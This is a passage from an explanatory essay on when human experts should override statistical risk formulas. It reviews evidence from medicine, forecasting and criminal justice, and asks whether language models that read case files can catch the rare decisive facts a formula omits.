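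The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of those children were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had also had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six. Acting on every gut feeling would have caught those two infections and raised 44 false alarms.

These numbers are close to the invented agency's. The missed infections made up 0.18% of the cases, compared with 0.2% for the agency's broken legs. The doctors caught 33% of them and had a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. If a missed infection and a false alarm were equally bad, two false alarms, or one in about 1,700 healthy or mildly ill children, would have canceled out the benefit of the infections the doctors caught. The doctors had 22 times that many false alarms.

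But a missed case of meningitis is far worse than an unnecessary second look. Acting on gut feelings is worthwhile if missing a serious infection is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easy to accept if acting means a fuller examination, but harder if it means hospital referral for every child who prompts a gut feeling. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a careful examination, advice from a more experienced doctor and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They warn that automatic referral could fill emergency departments with children who don't need to be there. The ratio of 22 is very uncertain because it depends on two children, and it would have been 44 if the doctors had had no gut feeling about one of them.

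The doctors also didn't always act on their gut feelings. They did not refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, though they had recorded a gut feeling about four of these nine.

Apart from convulsions and reduced consciousness, the strongest influence on gut feeling was a parent's worry that this illness was different from earlier ones. It multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by 36 after allowing for other signs. Doctors were also more likely to have a gut feeling if the child had lost weight, did not laugh or seemed drowsy. Parents know what their child is like with an ordinary cold, and a doctor who sees the child for ten minutes doesn't, so their worry is valuable private information. A gut feeling raised the chance of a serious infection from about 0.2% to 4.4%. That is a large change, but it isn't decisive enough to count as a broken leg, because 44 of the 46 children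 who prompted a gut feeling were not seriously infected.

Parental worry and drowsiness are ordinary predictors that a form could record. The study also included no formula, and the doctors were doubting their own assessment, so the results can't show whether a gut feeling would improve a good prediction rule that already included those signs.

The result also does not hold everywhere. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019) found that a clinician's gut feeling about a feverish child was of limited use in predicting a serious bacterial infection, especially if the clinician was a trainee paediatrician. Parents' worry was also of little use. A doctor's sense of reassurance did predict that the child had no such infection. In Flanders, more experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings than junior ones, but theirs were no more accurate.

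### Radiologists who had the patient's history

Experience with a patient's parents is hard to separate from ordinary medical judgment, but an experiment can separate the two by giving facts to some doctors and withholding them from others. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For some readings they also had the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For some they had the predictions of an AI system that used only the image. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's stated probability was from the verdict of five chest specialists.

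A patient's history can help to interpret a shadow on the lung, which might be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and the lack of one makes cancer more likely. Having the history brought the radiologists 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict, a small gain. The specialists had seen the history too, which probably made agreement easier.

The AI's predictions made no difference to the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Its AUC was 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with those of radiologists who had the patient's history reached 0.88. So the radiologists knew something useful that the AI did not, but they failed to combine it with the AI's predictions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. The radiologists gave the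 predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. Federal probation officers made a similar mistake when they counted drug problems twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it.

The clinical history consists of ordinary predictors, many of them routine measurements. The AI lacked them because American privacy rules require people to check such notes by hand before researchers can use them for training.

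### Sales planners and weather forecasters

Companies that forecast sales by computer often let planners adjust the results, and they learn within weeks or months whether an adjustment helped. In 2009 Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos reported on more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. At three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners who lowered a forecast were much more likely to improve it than those who raised it. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests wishful thinking about sales.

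One plausible explanation for the difference between large and small changes is that a planner needs a definite reason, such as a lost customer or a cancelled promotion, to make a large change. A small change may be only tinkering. Knowing that a product's only buyer has gone out of business comes very close to knowing about a broken leg. Planned promotions are more ordinary, and a company can add them to the formula once it has records of enough earlier ones.

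Fogliato and colleagues summarise later research on pricing and stock control, which has produced mixed results. Several studies found that overrides can reduce performance. After a field experiment with car-industry merchants, published in 2020, Kesavan and Kushwaha suggested that firms should reconsider whether to let managers override such tools. People did better with unusual products or quotes. In 2010, Van Donselaar and others found that store managers could improve on an automatic ordering system by considering the cost of handling goods in the shop. The managers were pursuing a goal that the system left out, so their success is weak evidence that they could forecast demand better.

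Weather forecasting provides a better test of prediction in rare events. A 2014 study by Novak and colleagues compared forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center with the computer models that guided them. For days with at least an inch of rain, the forecasters' next-day predictions were 20% to 40% better than those of two American models over two decades, and 5% to 15% better than those of the leading European model. As in sales, large departures did well. The forecasters' changes to temperature predictions generally helped a lot when they were at least 8°F (about 4.4°C).

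The forecasters could not beat the best statistical product, though, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. Some of the forecasters' contribution evidently came from knowing a model's regular mistakes, which a formula can also learn. Heavy rain is rare, but the models already predict it, so a forecaster who improves on their predictions isn't supplying a decisive fact that they omit.

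### What the successes have in common

The cases differ in what people knew and in how soon they could find out whether they were right:

| Setting | What people had that the score lacked | Kind of fact | When they learned the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, faulty scores | Correct county records and the call itself | Input error | Usually never |
| Hotline, child in custody | Where the child was | Close to a broken leg, but for the decision | Usually never |
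| Doctors and sick children | Parents' worry, the child's manner | Ordinary predictors | Within days, if they heard |
| Radiologists | Notes, vital signs, laboratory results | Ordinary predictors | Not during the experiment |
| Sales planners | News about customers and promotions | Mostly ordinary predictors, a few broken legs | Within weeks or months |
| Weather forecasters | Knowledge of the models' mistakes | Ordinary predictors and faults in the formula | The next day or soon after |

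In nearly all of these cases, people had facts that the score lacked or had wrong. Having such facts is the best-supported condition for useful human input, but it isn't enough. The probation officers who overrode the PCRA knew plenty that it left out. So did the bail judges, and only an estimated 10% of them beat the formula.

A strong, known causal link seems to matter more for telling good overrides from bad ones. The case of the child in custody has such a link, and the case of the bankrupt customer would too. Loose links, such as the one between a parent's worry and an infection, gave many false alarms for each catch. But hotline workers who read the correct records didn't need to know why the score was wrong.

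Quick feedback is the least clearly necessary of these conditions. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's call screeners did not learn what happened to families after their recommendation, yet the screeners resisted many faulty scores. But feedback may be what makes people reliable over thousands of cases. Weather forecasters and sales planners get more of it than anyone else in the table, and on average they improved on their computers' forecasts. Their employers can also use the feedback to see which adjustments to stop.

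Hardly any of these successes involved a true broken leg, so they are only indirect evidence that a person will notice one. The hotline researchers could count the scores that workers corrected because they had the right scores for comparison. No one has a similar list of the rare, decisive facts that a formula omitted, including the ones nobody noticed, so we don't know how often people catch them.

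## Why people see too many exceptions, and rules that limit overrides

Psychologists have more direct evidence on whether people leave a formula alone when nothing decisive has turned up than on whether they catch the real exceptions. In a few experiments, they showed people a formula's answer, told them how often the formula was right, and let them override it whenever they liked.

### When people can see the formula's answer

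In the 1960s the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied how well people can tell psychosis from neurosis using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. His formula adds a patient's scores on three of the inventory's scales, subtracts the scores on two others, and diagnoses psychosis if the result is 45 or more. According to the 1989 review in *Science* by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, the formula correctly diagnosed 70% of 861 new patients. The 29 judges who read the same profiles, some of them experienced psychologists, averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

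Goldberg and a colleague then had judges practise on profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back. After some 4,000 practice judgments, no judge was as accurate as the formula. Finally, the researchers gave some of the judges the formula's answer for each profile. Most of them improved a little, but all would have done better by always following the formula.

In 1984 Leli and Filskov ran a similar study on diagnosing progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. Their formula was right in 83% of new cases. Among clinicians who saw the formula's answers, the inexperienced were right in 68% of cases and the experienced in 75%. If the diagnosis was a simple yes or no, the experienced clinicians' overrides introduced 8 more errors than they corrected in every 100 cases. For example, if they had overridden the formula in 20 of 100 cases, they would have been right in 6 of those and wrong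 in 14.

Knowing more about the subject doesn't always help. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe an experiment in which people guessed which baseball players had won an annual award. The researchers told them, correctly, that 70% of the time the winner came from the team that finished higher in the league. Anyone who always followed this rule would have got 14 answers right. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer. The knowledgeable group did worse, although they could probably remember more of the winners, and they reported using the rule less often.

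In the personality-test and brain-damage experiments, people had only the test scores that the formula used, so they couldn't have found a broken-leg fact. Whenever they departed from the formula, they were weighing the same scores differently. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether people follow the formula when there is no such fact, though a poor test of whether they would notice one.

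The 1989 review concluded that clinicians who can freely override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. The reviewers thought clinicians might gain an advantage if they overrode less often, but said nobody had studied this adequately. In 1993 they still called the number of settings studied unfortunately small.

Extra information doesn't seem to solve the problem. Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies in 1966 and found that experts did not beat the formulas even when they had information the formulas lacked, such as an interview. Dawes and colleagues describe an example from Pennsylvania, where interviewers met prisoners in 1977 and 1978 and rated their prospects on parole. None of the ratings had a correlation above .06 with how the parolees did over the next year. A formula with three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches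 of prison rules) reached a modest .22. The interviewers also had background facts of this kind.

A test by Dawes at the University of Oregon suggests why a striking fact often fails to make someone an exception. The psychology department had a rule that screened out applicants with low grades and test scores. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only the applicants who passed, but he secretly included anyone below the cut-off who seemed to have a strength that the numbers left out. No one on the committee noticed, and the committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

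The test measured the committee's opinion, not the students' later success, so it can't show that the rejected applicants would have done badly. But it suggests that anyone who thinks they have found an exception would do well to ask how many people with ordinary scores have the same special feature.

### Where false exceptions come from

People often don't find out how their earlier exceptions turned out. Goldberg's 1970 paper, *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who learns what happened to people only irregularly and unreliably, and so doesn't know the base rate either. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their prognoses against their clients' lives years later, and how many keep careful records, since people tend to remember their old predictions as better than they were.

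Feedback alone isn't enough, though, because Goldberg's judges had the right answer on the back of every practice profile. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, cites the psychologists Kahneman and Klein on when to expect experts to beat formulas. The events must be highly predictable, and the expert must have plenty of practice and prompt feedback. Weather forecasters come close to meeting all three conditions, while parole officers usually have only the practice. Goldberg's judges had practice and feedback, but an MMPI profile may not contain enough information to separate psychosis from neurosis much better than the formula did.

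Hindsight can make feedback misleading. Dawes and colleagues argue that people confuse being able to explain an outcome with being able to predict it. Suppose a parolee is arrested, and the parole officer remembers that the parolee quarrelled with a brother a month earlier. The quarrel now looks like a warning that the score missed. But the officer has worked backwards from the arrest and hasn't considered the parolees who quarrelled with their brothers and stayed out of trouble. The officer could also choose from months or years of events in the parolee's life, whereas a prediction can use only what people know on the day they make it.

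Professionals also see an unusual selection of people. Suppose a psychologist who assesses only young offenders notices that half of them have slight irregularities in their brain waves. The psychologist may take this as a sign of delinquency, even if the irregularities are just as common among young people who have never been in trouble. Because the psychologist never tests those people, more experience won't correct the mistake.

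Even a real sign can mislead someone who ignores the base rate. Suppose a sign appears in 10% of people with brain damage and 5% of people without it, and 10% of a clinic's patients have brain damage. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have brain damage, and 10 of them show the sign. Of the other 900, 45 show it. So only 10 of the 55 patients with the sign, or about 18%, have brain damage.

The sign has nearly doubled the probability of damage, from 10% to 18%, but a clinician who diagnoses damage because of it will be wrong more than four times out of five. For damage to be more likely than not in this clinic, the sign would have to be more than nine times as common among patients with damage as among the others. In a specialist unit where half of the patients have brain damage, the same weak sign would raise the probability to 67%. A clinician who trained in such a unit may have good reason to trust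 the sign there but be wrong to trust it in the clinic.

### What Meehl heard in case conferences

Meehl (1973), in *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, complains that clinicians forget base rates when they meet to discuss a patient. The paper is a deliberate polemic, and Meehl calls its list of errors impressionistic, so it can't be used to estimate how common each error is. But it describes, from a participant's view, how a group of intelligent people can wrongly convince themselves that a patient is an exception.

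One error is to draw conclusions from a handful of incidents. Over a few hours or days, almost anyone will do something that fits almost any trait, and nobody knows why the staff noticed and remembered the incidents they did. A team that already doubts the formula will therefore find behaviour to support its doubts.

Staff also mention facts that are true but make no difference. For example, once they have narrowed the diagnosis to three possibilities, knowing that the patient did badly at school doesn't help them choose if that is common in all three. Sometimes they accept loose inferences in support of their own view but demand hard evidence for a colleague's.

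Some errors make a serious sign look harmless. Meehl imagines a clinician who hears that a patient stores leftover pancakes in the attic and replies that Uncle George used to do that too. The clinician concludes that the patient is well, when the better conclusion is that Uncle George was not well. At a real case conference, about a patient who had seen a Ku Klux Klansman in the living room threatening her with a knife, a nurse objected that she had had an imaginary companion as a little girl.

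The psychologists at these meetings also tended to apologise when a test disagreed with a first-year trainee psychiatrist's impression, even though an MMPI profile summarises 550 answers. The group received every remark with the same friendly attention, so nobody learned which arguments were bad. Meehl wrote that it is "most emphatically not clear" when people should use their heads instead of the formula.

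Researchers have studied the same problem more systematically by splitting people's judgments into three parts. The first is the weighted sum of the recorded facts that best reproduces a person's judgments. The second is random, because people judge the same case differently on different days. The third is consistent but doesn't fit a weighted sum, and it should contain any talent for spotting special combinations of facts. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted sum is related to what happens. This helps explain why the low-skill bail judges would have done better by sticking to their own usual pattern. But the research concerns facts that people can code, so it can't rule out a benefit from private information.

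### Keeping a record of exceptions

Meehl's remedy was to have clinicians write down their predictions, and how confident they are, before anyone knows the outcome. After enough cases, someone looks at those where the clinician and the formula disagreed and counts how often each was right at each level of confidence. If a clinician beats the formula when very sure, the clinic lets that clinician overrule it when equally sure. Otherwise, the clinic follows the formula.

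The plan is very slow for rare facts. If a careful clinician overrules the formula in one case out of 250, the clinic will have 20 overrides to examine after 5,000 cases, which would take ten years at 500 patients a year. If 15 of those overrides were right, the clinician's true success rate on overrides could plausibly be anything from about 51% to 91%, which is just enough to show that they help. If 14 were right, the lower limit is about 46%, and the clinic can't be sure. The clinic could find out sooner about a clinician who overrides often, but that clinician's exceptions are the least likely to be broken legs.

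Combining the records of many clinicians would be faster, provided the clinic sorted their overrides by reason. Singh, Gupta and colleagues, who work for a health-care company, propose something like this for AI systems that recommend treatments in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). They would record each override together with the patient's condition, the clinician's skill in that area and what happened to the patient later. One of their five types of override covers private information, such as a patient telling the doctor that they have stopped taking their medicine. For that type, they propose adding the missing fact to the system's inputs.

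Another type of override has nothing to do with the patient. In Singh and colleagues' example, a nurse practitioner agrees that a heart patient should have a certain drug but refers the patient to a cardiologist because he has never started anyone on it. If most clinicians in an organisation did the same, a system that learned from their overrides would wrongly stop recommending the drug. Accepting a recommendation can be just as uninformative, since some clinicians accept nearly everything. Clinicians would not label their own overrides, so the system would have to infer the reasons from patterns. Singh and colleagues have not yet published results.

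### Giving the formula what people notice

A clinician who notices something useful can record the observation and use the formula to weight it, instead of overruling the formula.

In 1972, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn studied pathologists who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was untreatable at the time. The pathologists rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, then rated the overall severity of the disease. Dawes and colleagues report that the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. When Einhorn combined the nine ratings with a statistical formula, the result predicted survival modestly but significantly. The pathologists had picked up useful information from the slides but lost it when they combined the features in their heads.

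The same approach might deal with some of the medical studies in which doctors beat a formula. In 1989 a critical care specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the specialist may have noticed valid signs that the system lacked. They add that its successor, APACHE-III, later outperformed such judgments about which patients would survive to leave hospital. That fits their view that a better formula can match an expert who has private information, although they don't say whether APACHE-III improved because of extra signs or better weights.

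Dawes and colleagues would let people enter even a vague overall impression, such as how much they liked an interviewee, because people could then check the records to see whether it predicted anything. They also answer the complaint that formulas are rigid by noting that statisticians can update the weights as new outcomes come in.

Coding works well for ordinary predictors like the nine features of the slides. A fact as rare as a broken leg instead needs a stop item, which someone must think of beforehand.

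### Banning overrides, or keeping them for people with a good record

Helmus advises evaluators who assess men charged with or convicted of sexual offences never to override a risk scale. Helmus accepts that the scales leave out relevant facts, but argues that predictions get worse when evaluators adjust the results to account for them. Helmus cites the large Canadian study of the LS/CMI and a 2009 meta-analysis that found three studies of such overrides, all with the same result.

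Helmus recognises that the ban has limits. No one has validated a scale for women who have committed sexual offences, so an evaluator's own judgment is the best option for them. Helmus also ends by advising evaluators not to move too far from the scales' estimates "in the absence of exceptional circumstances", which again raises the question of who decides what is exceptional.

A milder rule would let some people override and not others. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, using records from free health checks for Chinese couples planning a pregnancy. The records included doctors' judgments of whether each couple had a high risk of an abnormal birth, along with the outcome. They trained a model on about 150,000 cases and compared it with each doctor. The model predicted only moderately well, with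 an AUC just above 0.68, but it outperformed 46.1% of the doctors by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

They then replaced those doctors' diagnoses with the model's and kept everyone else's. On a separate set of cases, the combined system flagged a 46.6% larger share of abnormal births and wrongly flagged a 10.1% smaller share of normal births. Choosing between doctor and model case by case worked no better than choosing doctor by doctor.

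This is good evidence for looking at individual records, but it doesn't show that the remaining doctors should be allowed to overrule a formula. Feng and colleagues kept the doctors they couldn't show to be worse than the model, whereas Meehl wanted clinicians to prove they were better. The typical doctor had about 400 diagnoses in the data, enough to judge general accuracy, but these would include very few broken-leg cases. The doctors also made their diagnoses without seeing the model's predictions, so the results can't show which of them would override it sensibly.

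We can compare these rules using the invented agency, which has 200 broken legs in 100,000 cases. Take the version in which staff catch 90% of the broken legs and raise false alarms in 1% of ordinary cases. Suppose the most careful fifth of the staff handle a fifth of the cases and catch the same share of broken legs, but raise false alarms in only 0.1% of ordinary cases. Suppose also that if staff could override only for facts on a written list, and only after checking them, they would catch half as many broken legs and raise false alarms in 0.01% of ordinary cases.

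| Rule | Broken legs caught | False alarms | Correct predictions, compared with the formula alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may override | 180 | 998 | 618 fewer |
| Nobody may override | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Only the most careful fifth may override | 36 | 20 | 20 more |
| Anyone may override, but only for checked facts on a list | 90 | 10 | 82 more |

Nobody has measured the rates for the last two rules, so the table shows only the rates they would need to work. The written list would beat a ban if staff raised false alarms in fewer than about one in 890 ordinary cases. The federal probation service also had a list, but it named broad groups of people, such as those convicted of sex offences, rather than decisive facts an officer could check.

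### Testing whether people know something the formula doesn't

A ban on overrides may waste useful knowledge even if the formula is more accurate than the expert. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two numbers, one in the records and one that only the expert can see. The formula uses the recorded number precisely. The expert notices only whether each number is high or low, and is inconsistent too. The formula may predict much better, but the expert's opinion still contains information about the second number that nobody can extract from the records.

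Their test for this information is called ExpertTest. They first pair up patients with identical records and count the doctors' mistakes. For each pair, they then toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients, and count the mistakes again. They repeat this many times. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the records, it shouldn't matter which patient in a pair got which decision, and the real decisions should be no better than the shuffled ones. If the real decisions contain fewer mistakes than nearly all of the shuffled versions, the doctors were probably using something that isn't in the records.

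Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, into a number from 0 to 23. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of all the patients turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed admission. A more cautious rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time and sent home 3% of the patients who needed admission, compared with about 1% for the doctors.

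The swaps made the doctors look very different. A pair is informative only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two needed a bed. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, 44 were informative, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. Probably none of the 1,000 shuffled versions would do as well by chance, so the doctors almost certainly knew something that the score left out.

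Part of this result may come from how the study counted outcomes. It counted a patient as needing a bed if they had an urgent procedure in hospital, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of going home. Patients already in hospital may be more likely to have a procedure, which would make the decision to admit them look right. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist decides on the procedure, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

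The doctors' private information also needn't be about broken legs. Alur and colleagues mention that the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, an ordinary predictor of severe bleeding that a hospital could add to it. ExpertTest can show that the doctors have private information, but not what it is or which patients it concerns.

### Using people only where algorithms can't tell cases apart

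A later method is meant to identify the patients doctors should decide about. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) first choose a class of algorithms, such as all the models a hospital could realistically use. They then sort patients into groups within which none of these algorithms can tell who will have the outcome. In each group, the covariance between the outcome and any of the algorithms' predictions, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, must be close to zero. If the expert's opinion is still related to the outcome inside such a group, the expert is adding information that the algorithms can't.

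The researchers prove a minimum for how much this helps. Suppose they start with the group's average outcome as the forecast and adjust it for each patient according to the expert's opinion. The average squared error is then lower than any of the algorithms' by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's opinion and the outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. If the covariance is 0.1, the error falls by at least 0.04, before that allowance. If it is zero, the expert's opinion gets no weight and the forecast stays at the group's average.

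Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, tried this on the same emergency patients, sorting them into seven groups that no simple decision tree could divide further. Adding the doctors' decisions to the forecasts reduced the squared error on 724 test patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could be due to chance. But doctors were more useful in some groups than in others. One policy let doctors decide only for the group where they added most, and automatically admitted or discharged the other 86% of patients, group by group. This cut the share of patients admitted from 77.0% to 53.6% among those who didn't need a bed, and from 99.7% to 97.4% among those who did.

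That is roughly 98 fewer unnecessary admissions among the test patients, but about 7 more people sent home who needed to be admitted. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use, because guidelines call for a rule that catches at least 99% of such patients. The figures probably also overstate how well the policy works, since the researchers chose it from 2,187 candidates after seeing how they did on the test patients.

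The X-ray study by Alur and colleagues shows more clearly that a person can add information the algorithms miss. Eight algorithms and three radiologists examined 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the study judged their answers against the majority verdict of five other radiologists. On average, the three radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapse in the same 148 patients, almost 30% of the total, and within this group the radiologists could still tell some of the healthy lungs from the collapsed ones.

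The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. The second cleared 20 and missed 29, and the third cleared 8 and missed 7. Letting the radiologists overrule the algorithm in this group would therefore have produced one more correct diagnosis with the first or third radiologist, and nine fewer with the second.

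The radiologists' opinions were still informative. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the chance of one fell from 72% to 49%. That is a good reason to order another scan, but the case is then a toss-up, not an exception. As with the patient Jones, people often know something that justifies adjusting a forecast but not reversing it.

This method can't reveal much about true broken legs, since a decisive fact that affects one patient in 500 would hardly change the covariance in any group, and it could turn up in a group that the hospital had handed over entirely to the algorithm. Alur and colleagues prove a similar result for expert input richer than a yes or no, such as a doctor's free-text notes, provided that a model can turn the notes into a well-calibrated prediction.

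## Whether AI that reads the case file finds the facts a formula omits

Doctors' free-text notes, caseworkers' logs and interview transcripts contain many facts that no points table has a column for. An AI that reads text can use these facts without anyone choosing in advance which ones to include. This could undermine the last premise in the argument for keeping a person in charge, that no automatic system could catch the exceptions. But an AI can catch an exception only if the decisive fact is in the text it receives and it then gives that fact the right weight.

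### One file, three designs

Suppose an insurer wants to predict whether an injured packer, Ms K, will be back in her old job within six weeks. Its formula uses her age, occupation, injured body part and type of injury, and gives her a 90% chance. Her file has 40 pages of accident reports, medical certificates and notes of phone calls. On page 31, a claims handler has written that the packing plant closed for good on Friday and the owner dismissed everyone. The closure is a broken leg because anyone can confirm it by phone and it keeps Ms K out of her old job whatever her age or injury.

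In an extraction design, a language model fills in a form from the case file and a formula turns the form into a prediction. The form might ask whether Ms K has had surgery and whether her job involves heavy lifting. If it has no question about the plant, the closure is left out, just as it was with the old formula. The insurer could add the question "Does the job still exist?" only if somebody thought of closures in advance, and a clerk could answer it just as well. A catch-all question about anything else that might keep her off work would pick up the closure, but the formula would have no weight for the answer, so a person or another model would have to decide what to do with it.

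In a training design, a developer trains a model on several thousand closed files to predict each outcome from the text, so nobody has to choose the questions. But if plants closed in only three of 5,000 files, the model has three examples to learn from, which is the same problem the sociologist had with the 750 people. A language model has an advantage over an equation here, because it has already learned from ordinary English that closed plants don't employ anyone. But developers often cut long files to a maximum length, or compress each one into a summary or a few hundred numbers, and this can lose a single line about the closure on page 31 before training starts.

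A model trained on closed files can also underestimate a danger because workers responded to it. Suppose hotline workers have always investigated when a note mentions a certain danger, and the investigations have usually kept the child safe. In the files, the danger is usually followed by a good outcome, so the model learns to treat it as harmless. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this problem decision dependency. The usual remedy is to train only on families whom the workers didn't investigate. That works if the records contain everything that guided the workers' choices, so it may fail where workers act on information that isn't in the records.

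Zhang and Coston also tested whether language models account for the problem when asked to build a prediction model. Without a hint, six older models never did so for child welfare or health care. Five newer ones did so in 23% of their answers on child welfare and 2% on health care. In more than half of the newer models' answers on child welfare, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not account for it. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, nearly all the answers were right.

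In a direct design, someone gives a general model the whole file and asks for a prediction, without training it on the insurer's own cases. Meehl traced our confidence about broken legs to the enormous informal experience everybody has of them. A general model has learned much of that from text, so this design probably suits the closure best. It still fails if the file is too long for the model, or if the insurer's software passes on only the latest pages. Someone also has to give the model the figure that 90% of workers like Ms K go back. An insurer could combine the designs by keeping the formula's 90% and asking a general model only whether anything in the file rules that prediction out.

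### A result that involved no case files

*The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, reports that an AI system called FLAME was right about 75% of the time when it assessed the risk that people in a prison-diversion programme would reoffend. Traditional machine-learning models were right 45% to 60% of the time. This seems at first to show that machines can already find the facts a formula omits.

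Li, Shi and Ward (2024), in *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models*, tested a system called FLAME that used fixed fields, such as employment, schooling and drug problems, rather than case files. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each person's fields as a short prose profile, then trained GPT-3.5 on 3,000 machine-written explanations of how such profiles lead to a risk level. They based these explanations partly on the programme's own guide to calculating risk. FLAME predicted the risk level the programme had on record (moderate, high or very high), not whether anybody reoffended. It therefore learned to reproduce an existing rating, which is much easier than forecasting a crime.

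A profile can contain only what is in the fields behind it, plus what a model infers or knows from elsewhere. Inference can help with ordinary predictors. In a separate test on hospital records, Li and colleagues used FLAME to guess how much social support each patient had. The guesses raised the accuracy of predictions about where patients would go after hospital from about 65% to between 71% and 76%. But nobody can infer from a packer's age and sprained wrist that a plant has closed. A model's general knowledge can also be false. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to describe 50 American zip codes, it gave wrong information about 17 of them.

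*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a worse result for general knowledge alone. A language model saw only the standard fields about criminal defendants, and its predictions of recidivism explained nothing beyond what those fields already explained, even though the fields predicted poorly in that group and left plenty of room to improve. Mallari and others, whose study Zhang and Coston summarise, also found that language models generally did worse than the alternatives on recidivism. To beat the formula, AI will have to get the extra facts from the text of the case file.

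### The same people, with and without the text

The most encouraging evidence on recidivism comes from Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*. They studied 982 women and 1,649 men in low-security correctional facilities in the American Midwest, where residents send each other short written messages of praise and correction as part of their therapy. The researchers used a small language model to turn about 200,000 messages into numbers, and predicted who would be back in prison within three years. The entry records alone, which included the total from a 54-question risk questionnaire, gave an AUC just above 0.5. With the messages, the AUC rose to between 0.70 and 0.72.

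Part of that gain may come from timing, because residents wrote the messages during a stay of about four months, after the entry records were made. Messages between residents also differ from a case file. Nath and colleagues merged each resident's messages, about 78 on average, into a single profile, so one message containing a decisive fact would hardly have changed the profile.

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, compared several designs. Their 471 cases were clients of a charity that works with homeless people on the street, and the task was to predict which of four levels of housing each would reach. The fixed fields already included a few yes-or-no facts taken from the case notes, such as whether the client had refused services. In some tests, a language model also summarised the notes.

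| Model | Correct from fixed fields | Correct with summaries of the notes added |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model (a random forest) | 61.2% | Not tested |
| Language model trained on past clients | 70.2% | 68.6% |
| Smaller language model, no training on clients | 33.1% | 47.0% |
| Larger language model, no training on clients | 23.2% | 30.8% |

The test set had about 70 clients, so the trained model's drop from 70.2% to 68.6% amounts to roughly one person. The notes clearly helped the untrained models, but a single field helped more. When Lee and colleagues highlighted the best housing each client had reached before 2019, the smaller model's accuracy rose to 61.5% without any notes. The notes were short and lacked names and exact locations. *Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025) also uses notes from street outreach and predicts that they will be only weakly informative about housing.

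Hospital notes contain much more detail. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The best general model reading the discharge summary had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the best conventional model using fixed fields from the same hospital database. Giving GPT-5 the fields as well as the summaries lowered its AUC from 0.86 to 0.74. But in *Is Clinical Text Enough?*, El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues (2026) found that models they had trained on both notes and fields were best at predicting death within three months for 2,254 heart-failure stays at a Paris hospital. General models without such training were inconsistent.

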